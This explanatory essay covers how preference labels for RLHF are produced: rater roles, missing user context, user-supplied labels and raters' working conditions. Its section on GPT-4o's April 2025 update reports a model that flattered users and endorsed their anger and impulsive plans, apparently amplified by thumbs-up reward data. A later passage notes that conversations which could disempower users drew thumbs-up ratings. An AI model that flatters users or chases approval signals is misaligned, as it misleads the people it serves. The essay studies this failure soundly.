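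Another advantage of prescriptive guidelines, according to Röttger and colleagues, is that outsiders can read the encoded belief and dispute it. They can do this only if the guidelines are public. Surge took its document offline after Inc. asked about it, and Project Lily's rules became public through a leak. Descriptive annotation is difficult in practice because a survey needs many respondents. Röttger and colleagues cite a toxicity study that collected opinions from 641 people but covered only 15 examples.

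They are most critical of datasets that fall between the two kinds, because such data is neither a survey of people's beliefs nor a consistent application of one belief. Much preference data seems to be like this. Mercor's template first states that the aim is to learn which responses people prefer and why, then specifies which criterion raters should put first. A customer who used it would learn which responses people prefer when instructed to prioritise that criterion.

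### When a developer can overrule a rater

Suppose a cautious developer changes rater 3's headache vote from A to B. Rater 3 had picked A because many people can't afford to see a doctor today. The change gives B the majority and reverses the label. Whether the developer has corrected the data or falsified it depends on the rater's role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority.

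Under extension, raters stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every response, and should choose as the developer would. Rater 3 guessed wrong, so changing the vote is a correction that makes the label more accurate. The cost of a doctor's visit matters only if the developer thinks it does. Testing raters against the developer's own answers and dropping those who often differ also makes sense under this role.

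When ratings are treated as evidence, raters tell the developer something the developer doesn't already know. Whether a three-day headache needs a doctor today is a question of medical fact, so the developer can overrule rater 3 on the word of a doctor, but not on a hunch. Rater 3 has also supplied evidence that some users couldn't follow B's advice.

Raters can also be evidence of what a community thinks. The developer is then running a poll, and changing a vote would falsify it. Coyne argues that in such cases the developer should store the proportion of votes instead of the winner, because the poll measures the split. For the headache answers, the developer would record 60% for A, though five people are far too few to show what the public thinks.

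Under authority, a rater's vote counts because of who the rater is, whether or not the rater is right. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Changing rater 3's vote would be a distortion even if the developer knew far more about headaches, just as a well-informed official has no right to change a legislator's vote. But authority requires that the group be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer agree to be bound by its decisions. The five raters in the headache example meet neither condition, and neither do the contractors on most real projects.

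Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and the case for this is strong. Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they preferred raters who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. But for borderline cases, they told raters to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which gives raters a second role by relying on their own taste.

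He classes Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, because the researchers let crowdworkers interpret the key words and didn't filter them by agreement. He treats the Slack discussions of difficult cases as a minor inconsistency. The expanded instructions are a bigger one, because Anthropic used them to tell crowdworkers that an assistant shouldn't claim to have a son, rather than learning this from them. On that point, the crowdworkers were extending Anthropic's judgement.

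Coyne thinks raters may disagree so often partly because their roles are unclear. One rater tries to guess company policy, another reports what most people would think, and a third gives a personal opinion. His paper doesn't test this, but the control group in the hate speech experiment supports it somewhat. The InstructGPT survey is only weak evidence against it, because raters can each feel sure of what the instructions mean and still read them differently.

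A developer can also misdescribe its raters' role to the public. Coyne warns that a company may present raters as independent judges while keeping control of the outcome, so that some of the responsibility for harmful responses appears to pass to them. On this view, OpenAI may impose its own taste in emojis on Project Lily's contractors, because he thinks a company is entitled to decide its product's style, but it would be wrong to then describe that style as what people chose.

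His main recommendation is to replace one overall verdict with separate labels on separate questions, each from suitable raters. For the headache answers, the developer could decide on tone and length, and doctors could judge whether the warning signs are correct. Reasonable people disagree about how far to press a user who may not be able to afford a visit, so either the developer or a representative panel could settle that question.

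Coyne accepts that someone would still have to combine the answers, and says that choosing the weights raises the same question of whose judgement should count. An overall verdict already contains weights, but each rater sets them privately. With separate labels, the developer would have to decide openly how much readability to give up for a list of warning signs.

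## Judging for a user who is not there

Raters normally judge another person's request without knowing what that person wants, how much they already understand, what they stand to lose, or what happened after they read the answer. When a user tells a chatbot about a three-day headache, the rater doesn't know whether the user hit their head last week and usually can't ask. The five raters in the headache example each imagined a different user, and the stored label doesn't record any of those users.

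Suppose one rater compares the two headache answers twice. The first time, the rater imagines a thirty-year-old who worries easily about illness and gets headaches whenever work is busy. Response A is better for this person, because B's warning signs would probably cause alarm for no benefit. The second time, the rater imagines a seventy-year-old on blood thinners who fell in the kitchen last week. This person may be bleeding inside the skull, so Response B is far better because it advises seeing a doctor today, while A's advice to rest could be dangerous. The rater applied the same standard both times but reached opposite verdicts because the imagined user changed. Even with guidelines that put safety first, the rater has to guess who is asking.

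### How often the user's situation matters

Many prompts leave out important context. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used three models to check whether each of 3,580 queries from datasets for testing language models needed more context. All three flagged 1,881 of the queries, just over half.

The researchers then gave human raters invented context in the form of questions and answers. A rater judging replies to "Is coffee good for you?" might learn that the user has high blood pressure. When only the raters saw the context, their agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, though none of the increases was statistically significant. Raters with context also had to check each response against each answer before choosing, and this checking may account for part of the rise. Language models acting as judges agreed 8 to 11 points more often.

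Context also changed which model won. Without it, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When only the raters had the context, they still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%. When the models also had the context and wrote new responses, raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. GPT-4o probably won because it made better use of the context, not because raters changed their minds about the same answers.

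There is stronger evidence that context changes the verdict on health advice, although it comes from AI judges. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had professionals invent clients with different levels of vulnerability, then had a language model score chatbots' health and financial advice for safety. Advice scored 5 out of 7 when judged without information about the user, but 3 when judged for the most vulnerable clients. Adding facts that people said they would be likely to mention when asking for advice didn't close the gap, so a rater can't count on users to volunteer the details that matter.

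Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, tested this on real conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model scored ChatGPT's answers twice, first from the recent conversation alone and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk the first time became high-risk the second time, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Scores for fitness advice changed most, because fasting or heavy lifting is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder or a recent operation.

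A judge that receives a list of someone's illnesses may also look harder for danger, and the second set of scores covers only the 427 users with a revealing history. Still, a typical rater has even less information than the judge had in the first round. OpenAI's Project Lily gives contractors an overview of the user's past interactions, which is closer to what the judge had in the second round.

### Choosing a context before judging

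Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose splitting the judgement into two steps, first deciding what situation the user is in and then deciding which response is better in that situation. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it applies in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons require raters to make judgements that aren't basic.

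In their model, a rater who doesn't know the situation should weigh each possibility by how likely it is:

$$\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is a possible context, and $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of that context given the prompt. $\Delta_z$ is how much better response A is than response B in that context, so it is negative when B is better.

Suppose A is better by 1 for a user with an ordinary tension headache, and B is better by 4 for a user at risk of bleeding. A rater who thinks 10% of the people sending this prompt are at risk gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 and picks A. A rater who thinks 30% are at risk gets 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 and picks B. The raters agree about which answer suits which user and disagree only about who is likely to be asking, but the database records this as a disagreement about the answers.

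Pitis and colleagues also split a reward model's error into two parts. When the user has one specific context $c$ and the model assumes another, $\hat{c}$, the error has an upper limit:

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \leq |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

The hats mark the reward model's estimates. The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context, and the second is the difference that the wrong assumption makes. Suppose the headache user is the seventy-year-old, so the true value is −4. The reward model would have estimated −3 for this user, but it estimates 1 because it treats the case as an ordinary headache. Its total error is 5, of which 1 comes from the error in its estimate for this user and 4 from assuming the wrong user. Better labels on the ordinary case wouldn't remove those 4 points.

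This inequality doesn't show that finding the context is easier than judging without it. If the context were "the better response is B", judging would be trivial and all the difficulty would be in finding the context. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that useful contexts are somewhere in between, partly because one fact about a user can settle many comparisons.

One dataset tests whether reward models can use context. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its pairs of responses, each with two contexts that reverse the preference. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the response about vitamins and history, and a student entering a business competition should get the one about sales. The dataset has 10,167 cases for training and 1,000 for testing, each in two versions, one with a short criterion and one with a described scenario.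 In a check of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time.

The researchers retrained an existing reward model on this data and some ordinary preference data. They also tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own prompts. Those votes came with no context, so the researchers used GPT-4 to guess it.

| Test data | Retrained model, no context | Original model, with context | Retrained model, with context |
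|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal cases, short criterion | 51.1% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversal cases, described scenario | 51.1% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 guesses the context | 77.2% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 sees the user's vote before guessing | 77.2% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

The results on the reversal cases are impressive, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training and test cases through the same process and made them easy to judge once the context is known. On real votes, a guessed context raised the retrained model's accuracy by less than one point. The 90.9% isn't achievable in practice, because GPT-4 had already seen the answer. These results suggest that a reward model can learn to use the right context, but that guessing the context from the prompt and responses doesn't help much.

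A user's past choices may be a better source. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo make choices on their behalf. With no information about the user, the retrained model predicted 52.8% of these choices correctly. With a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices, it predicted 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it reached with the full profile. Real people are probably less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo playing a character, so their choices may be harder to predict.

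Later tests found that models still often fail to use context correctly even when they are given it. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) used comparisons that the right information about a user's values and preferred style should settle completely, but reward models given all of that information were right at most 75% of the time. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether language models can identify when a known preference should affect the answer, using pairs of contrasting situations. The best model chose the right reply in both situations for 66.4% of pairs, and the worst for 23.6%. When models wrote their own answers, they usually applied the preference in both situations. For example, one model was told that a user drank only hand-poured coffee, and it advised skipping the coffee on offer and visiting another shop, although the situation called for choosing from what was there.

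### Letting users label their own conversations

An apparent remedy is to ask the person who wrote the prompt, who doesn't have to imagine the user. Outsiders can be poor at reading people from their writing. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside annotators' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance. Naming an emotion is a different task from comparing two responses, but both require guessing what is going on in someone else's life.

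ChatGPT already asks some users to choose between two responses to their own prompt. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that a company can't check these choices in the usual ways, because it doesn't control what users ask and can't make them answer twice. Some users may click at random to get back to their conversation.

Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should pick the stronger model's response more often, while a careless one will pick each about half the time. They write the probability that a user picks the stronger model's response as:

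$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the whole population that would prefer that response, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $p$ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0, who chooses at random, picks it 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices, and the company drops the labels of the least attentive users.

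In the main experiments, 400 simulated users made 50 choices each. Cai and Li trained a language model directly on these choices and measured how often its responses beat those of the model they started from. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised this win rate by between 1 and 6 points in all four comparisons. In a separate test where the same model wrote both responses, filtering left the win rate at 59%. Training on the users who were actually the most attentive would have raised it to 67%, but the algorithm couldn't identify them without a stronger and a weaker model.

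These experiments don't test the main reason for asking users, which is that they know their own circumstances. Cai and Li couldn't hire real users, so they used a reward model to make the attentive choices, and it had no information about events such as a fall in the kitchen last week. The results show that the method can identify people who click at random if people behave as the formula assumes.

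The formula may also penalise users for the knowledge that makes their labels valuable. Suppose a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li acknowledge that this could be an attentive user whose prompts favour the stronger model only slightly ($p$ = 0.6, $\eta$ = 1) or a mostly careless one whose prompts favour it every time ($p$ = 1, $\eta$ = 0.2). Their main analysis avoids the problem by assuming that the average $p$ is known and the same for all users. An anxious user who carefully picks short, calm answers like A would then look careless if most people preferred the stronger model's longer ones. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which would help if the groups captured the relevant difference. They also suggest that engineers or language experts could label a few dozen comparisons to estimate $p$, but the company would then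 be judging users by a standard set by paid raters.

### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

Even attentive users can give a developer misleading feedback. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

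OpenAI's first account of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the problem. Neither account reports a test of the update without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much those ratings contributed.

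Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test that measured flattery. It had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

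The trial with users was a weak check on this problem. It relied on thumbs ratings, choices between responses and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so the model should have done well on that measure. The testers' impressions were more independent of the training signal, but they were vague, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. Their impressions might have been harder to dismiss if they had written down which replies bothered them and why. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good, and to giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

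### What happens after the label

Users' long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than their clicks, and the two can conflict. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations on Claude.ai that could disempower users in ways they would later regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such disempowerment. The paper acknowledges that some people may want to defer to an assistant. A thumbs-up does not show whether the user will be glad of the advice in a month or regret taking it.

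The seventy-year-old with the headache knows about the fall but may not know that it matters, and could easily pick A because it is reassuring. A rater following good medical guidelines would know that a fall matters but not that this user had one. Both give their label before anyone knows whether the user is bleeding. Even with users' complete ChatGPT histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could score only the risk of an answer, not what happened to the person who received it.

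If a developer asked users a week later how things went, a happy reply wouldn't show that the advice was good, because most headaches go away whatever a chatbot advises. A user who followed response A also can't know what would have happened with response B.

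## How working conditions shape the labels

Many raters know little about the user and are also short of time, training and job security. Their employers decide how long they can spend on a comparison, whom they can ask for help, and what happens when a reviewer dislikes their work. If the five raters in the headache example had only three minutes each and worried about losing their jobs, some might vote differently.

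Journalists and researchers have documented these conditions fairly well, but we mostly rely on workers' reports and inference to tell how they affect labels. Measuring these effects would require raters working under different conditions to label the same responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a framework for auditing preference data for bias that comes from the rater's state.

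A 2023 TIME report, among the best-known on annotators' working conditions, found that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour helping OpenAI make ChatGPT less toxic. They labelled passages of toxic text to train a filter to recognise it. They weren't choosing between responses, so their experience is poor evidence about preference labels.

### From developer to rater

Developers often have other companies hire and manage their raters. In a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic says that several data work platforms engage and manage the people who select preferred outputs. Google uses GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, among other suppliers. GlobalLogic gets some of its raters from at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States.

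The chain can be even longer in other kinds of data work. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes layers of contractors, brokers and suppliers in France and, to a lesser extent, Venezuela. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traces 17 firms operating in 43 African countries, mainly for North American and European clients, and says outsiders knew little about them because the industry is secretive.

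Raters find it harder to get questions answered when intermediaries stand between them and the researchers. The raters whom Stiennon and colleagues trained to judge summaries could ask the researchers questions in a chat room. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed seven in-house annotators and 40 from a supplier, who worked on answers that an AI system wrote using retrieved documents. The researchers sent feedback for the supplier's annotators in batches to an intermediary, who chose how to pass it on. Under that arrangement, a rater who asks whether readability should outweigh a list of warning signs might not get an answer until the batch is finished, and so would have to guess. This effect on the labels is an inference, but it doesn't depend on low pay, since all the annotators in the study earned well above the minimum wage.

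### Guessing what the client wants

Sociologists were studying the relationship between data workers and clients before RLHF became common. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two image-labelling companies. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company used about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them per picture or annotation. The researchers watched people work and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger suppliers and with engineers in Berlin who used labelled images.

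Miceli and colleagues found that annotators' own views mostly gave way to interpretations from people above them, whereas earlier research had often blamed biased labels on annotators' personal prejudices. At the Buenos Aires company, an annotator with a question took it to a reviewer, who could pass it to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client. People at the labelling companies told the researchers, in varying words, that "quality" meant doing what the client expects.

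Annotators still deferred to the client when they had no instructions. A potential client asked the Buenos Aires team to count the vehicles in a video of a petrol station and to invent its own categories. The team wasn't sure whether an SUV was a car, and its quality analyst described trying to imagine what the client would value most. A reviewer on the team recalled an earlier project where she had been certain of her interpretation but concluded that she had been wrong after the client rejected it.

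A rater who thinks like this would choose whichever headache answer the developer seems likely to prefer. A developer wants this if it means raters to extend its judgement, in Coyne's sense. But a developer that treats the votes as evidence of what people like would learn only what raters think the developer likes.

The annotators rarely felt that anyone was imposing a view on them. One man in Sofia, who sorted photographs of faces by age, sex and seven ethnic categories, insisted that "everything is clear!" Miceli and colleagues take this as a sign that workers had come to see the client's categories as natural. They may be right, but several of the Sofia interviews were in limited English, and they acknowledge that some people oversimplified their answers. Clear instructions also made tight deadlines easier to meet, which gave workers a practical reason to welcome the client's categories.

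In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) place more weight on economic dependence. They studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 210 instruction documents, observation, and interviews with 41 data workers, six managers and eight people who commissioned data. "Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for the arrangement of texts, habits and objects through which power operates. Here it includes the instructions, the interface and the performance metrics. Miceli and Posada conclude that workers who badly need the money follow instructions and avoid questioning them.

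Raters who are afraid to object to the guidelines will follow them anyway. This is useful to the developer if the guidelines are good, but it also carries any mistakes in them into the labels.

Neither study examined RLHF. The first covered image labelling, and the second covered data work in general and appeared about six months before ChatGPT. Rating chatbot responses usually leaves more room for personal judgement than outlining a dented car door, so the client's influence could be weaker. It could also be stronger, because raters have more reason to wonder what the client wants when there is no obviously right answer. More recent fieldwork doesn't settle this. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), for example, is an eight-month ethnography of Bangladeshi platform workers whose jobs ranged from data cleaning to content moderation and image labelling.

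### What a time limit does

Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. In September, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) said that poor conditions familiar from the Global South were also widespread in the United States. Both organisations campaign on the issue and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The sample also mixes chatbot and search raters with content writers, moderators and others.

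| Reported by respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| Have to meet an average estimated time for each task | 69% |
| Get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, several times a week or more | 46% |
| Get such tasks less often, but at least once a month | 37% |
| Find the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear | 14% |
| Receive no pay for training time | 26% |
| Receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
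| Have experienced a suspension | 31% |

The report's headline figure is that 87% of respondents "regularly" get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but this includes people who said it happens about once a month. The 46% figure is a better guide to how many face the problem routinely.

The median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of the workers whose tasks had estimated times said the times were often too short to complete the task accurately. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring an effect on labels, but it relies on workers' opinions of their own accuracy.

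A time limit can also reduce hourly pay for careful work. One worker at Telus, another Google supplier, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that anyone who takes ten minutes on a five-minute task receives five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, which another Telus worker gave as the top of the company's pay range, someone who takes ten minutes effectively earns $7 an hour.

Five minutes may not be enough for an ordinary comparison. Raters in the study on marking passages took about seven minutes just to choose between two long responses. With a five-minute limit, a rater would have to work the last two minutes unpaid or skip part of the task. They might skip fact-checking and judge by length, layout and tone. For the headache pair, this might favour A, because it is quick to read, or B, because a long list of causes looks thorough. A developer could test this by giving raters the same medical comparisons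 with different time limits and checking their choices against those of doctors.

Time limits probably also affect which comparisons a rater judges. More than 60% of the survey's respondents said they at least occasionally skip tasks or pass them on because they have too little time. If the hardest comparisons go to raters who are willing to rush them, the labels on those comparisons may be the least reliable in the dataset.

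Well-qualified raters report similar pressure. In 2026 the Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications specialist who had trained models for a leading AI company through a talent platform. The client sharply reduced the time for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over, while the number of workers on the project tripled. Her paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over her last two weeks. Hers is one anonymous account, but it shows that pressure can come from scarce work as well as from a timer. When any task might be the last one available that day, a rater has little reason to turn down a comparison they don't understand.

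Unpaid preparation also gives raters a reason to read the guidelines quickly. An AI fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that projects often went through three or four quick revisions of the instructions. Raters who aren't paid to study each revision may well keep applying an older one. The fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work, though workers have an obvious reason to blame the instructions.

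### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

The most detailed reporting on people who rate chatbot responses concerns GlobalLogic. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli (2025) reposts an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former workers there. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", many of whom had advanced degrees. One worker described an ordinary preference task in which she saw a prompt with two responses, chose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and rated any violations.

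Another rater told the Guardian that her time limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes longer, and she said this made her question the quality of her work. Bloomberg had already reported in 2023, in a passage quoted in OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans*, that Google's contract workers could have as little as three minutes to audit answers, some of which concerned medication doses.

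In December 2024, Google told raters working on its Gemini models that they could no longer skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, even on healthcare. It told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. For the headache question, a rater could judge that B is clear and well organised without knowing whether its warning signs are correct. A developer that keeps the note can discount the rating or send the pair to a doctor, but without the note the rating looks the same as a doctor's. One super rater said he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he knew nothing about either.

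GlobalLogic also had several raters judge the same case, and when their ratings differed, they met to reach a consensus. One worker said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". As with the discussions among Stiennon and colleagues, the final labels don't show whether a rater spotted a mistake or gave in. An agreement rate would therefore partly measure how the meetings went. Storing each rater's first answer along with the final one would solve this.

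Google disputes that these ratings train its models. It told the Guardian, in a statement Futurism also reports, that the ratings are one of many measures it combines to assess how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a rushed rating would distort Google's assessment of its chatbot without entering a reward model. It could still influence the chatbot indirectly, for instance if Google used the ratings to decide which version to release.

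Working conditions could also affect labels indirectly, through automated rating. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes WIRED's finding, based on internal documents, that GlobalLogic seemed to be using raters to train a system that could rate responses automatically. Such a system could learn the habits raters develop under time pressure and apply them to far more responses than people could judge. WIRED's cautiously worded finding doesn't contradict Google's statement, which covers only direct effects.

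More than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in 2025, according to Goreja's *Business Standard* summary of the WIRED report. Some said they lost their jobs because they had raised concerns about pay and conditions, and two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board. Google replied that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. When a supplier loses many raters at once, the standard raters apply can change partway through a dataset, though nobody has reported measuring such a change in this case.

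### Secrecy and sudden removal

Suppliers often don't tell raters who the client is. In an interview on Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023), the journalist Josh Dzieza said that projects have code names and that companies tell annotators not to discuss their work, even with colleagues. A GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that she and her colleagues had no idea how their ratings would be used.

A rater who doesn't know what the product is for has even less information about who the user might be. The headache answers might be for a general chatbot, a hospital website or an app for people with anxiety, and the better answer could be different for each. Secrecy may also have a benefit, since raters can't favour a client's model if they don't know whose it is, and their answers are independent if they can't confer. Both effects are inferred. A supplier could keep the benefit by describing the intended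 users without naming the client.

Raters can also lose their work without learning what they did wrong. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who wrote and checked mathematical problems for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier deactivated his account and told him it couldn't give details of the violation. About half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour instead of the advertised $50. His job was different from preference rating, but the platform also reviews rating work. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their response. Managers advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of properly considering their appeals.

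A rater in this position has good reason to choose whatever a reviewer is likely to accept. Rater 3 preferred A because many people can't afford to see a doctor today, an unusual reason that is hard to defend to a reviewer with a checklist. Voting for B would be safer. If enough raters vote for the safer option, the labels will show more agreement than there is among the raters. The survey and interviews support the claim that raters have reason to vote this way, because only 14% of respondents found the metrics completely clear and many feared suspension. But they contain no direct evidence of how often such fears change a vote.

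### Using AI and choosing the worst answer

Some raters use chatbots to do their work. Cox (2026) reports on three contractors working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Two of them said that suppliers had dismissed people for using AI, and one described seeing it "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one for a task.

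When an annotator has a language model choose a label, the developer has paid for a person's judgement but the dataset contains the model's. The developer may also be paying far more for that label than if it had asked the model directly. Nobody has published a count of these labels, so we can't tell how many there are.

Contractors who review other contractors' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Their instructions, set out in an internal document, are to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to use AI detectors, because these are unreliable. They are also not to explain their suspicions, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. This secrecy is a reasonable way to catch cheats, but it leaves an honest rater who happens to write like a chatbot unable to correct the impression. Most of the signs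 also depend on written work. If a rater only clicks A or B, reviewers can check only speed, and the rater can get past that check by waiting before submitting.

Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage. This person either chose at random, without looking at the responses, or deliberately picked the worst one. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

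A rough calculation suggests that deliberate sabotage does more damage than carelessness. Suppose careful raters choose the better response 75% of the time. Raters who choose at random are then right 50% of the time, and saboteurs who reverse their honest choices are right 25% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the overall share of correct labels falls to 72.5%. If one in ten is a saboteur, it falls to 70%, because each saboteur cancels out one careful rater. A single saboteur among hundreds of raters would barely change the overall share, but any comparison that only the saboteur judged would probably have the wrong label.

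Test questions with known answers should catch someone who always picks the worst response. They are less likely to catch someone who does so occasionally, because careful raters also get some test questions wrong.

### Better jobs and better checks

Not all raters work under these conditions. Mercor told CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that its AI training jobs, which include writing material as well as judging it, pay $105 an hour on average. That is seven times the median in the union's survey, and Mercor said it pays up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry. A screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write said she enjoyed it and compared it to working with a student who is improving. A psychiatrist earning $350 an hour has much less reason to rush or to judge subjects they don't understand. But Mercor also hired two of the contractors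 in the 404 Media report, so high average pay evidently doesn't stop people from using AI.

Many of the union's respondents still valued working from home at hours they chose, and 34% reported having a disability. One GlobalLogic contractor had moved to online work after catching COVID three times in an on-site job. This flexibility could also improve the data, because it brings in raters whose circumstances differ from those of people who can work in an office. A rater with a chronic illness may read the headache question differently from a healthy one.

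Some suppliers offer protections that respondents to the survey often lacked. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA used two suppliers, Scale AI and Translated. According to NVIDIA, Translated pays active annotators at least their local minimum wage and lets them contact a human representative and appeal bad reviews through an official process. It also limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work. If the appeals process works as NVIDIA describes, a rater with an unusual but defensible view has less reason to hide it.

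Suppliers and developers can also test raters before they start. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, annotators first rated and ranked 100 samples with known answers, and only those who agreed closely enough with experts could continue. External annotators worked only on neutral prompts, such as factual questions, so that they did not see distressing material.

Such a test can remove signal as well as noise, in Kraus and Kroll's sense. If the headache pair were one of the samples and the experts had chosen B, choosing A would count against raters 1, 2 and 3, whatever their reasons.

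## What choices, rankings and scores can record

Even a rater with plenty of time, a secure job and full knowledge of the user can answer only in the format the screen offers. Suppose a rater thinks both answers to a question about a headache are bad because neither asks whether the user has hit their head. If the only buttons are A and B, the rater has to pick one, and the database records it as "chosen" even though the rater wouldn't give it to anyone.

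| Format | What survives | What disappears | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two | Which is better | How much better, and whether both are bad | 1 bit |
| Choice with a tie option | Also whether they are about equal | Whether a tie means both good, both bad or "can't tell" | 1.6 bits |
| Five-point strength of preference | Also a rough size for the difference | Whether both are bad, and what "much better" means to this rater | 2.3 bits |
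| Strict ranking of four | The order of all four | The gaps between them, and whether any is good | 4.6 bits |
| Separate scores for four, from 1 to 7 | How good each one is, and rough gaps | Differences smaller than one point, and what a 5 means to this rater | 11.2 bits |
| Scores for two on three attributes, from 1 to 7 | Some of the reasons for a verdict | How the rater weighs the attributes, and any reason not on the list | 16.8 bits |

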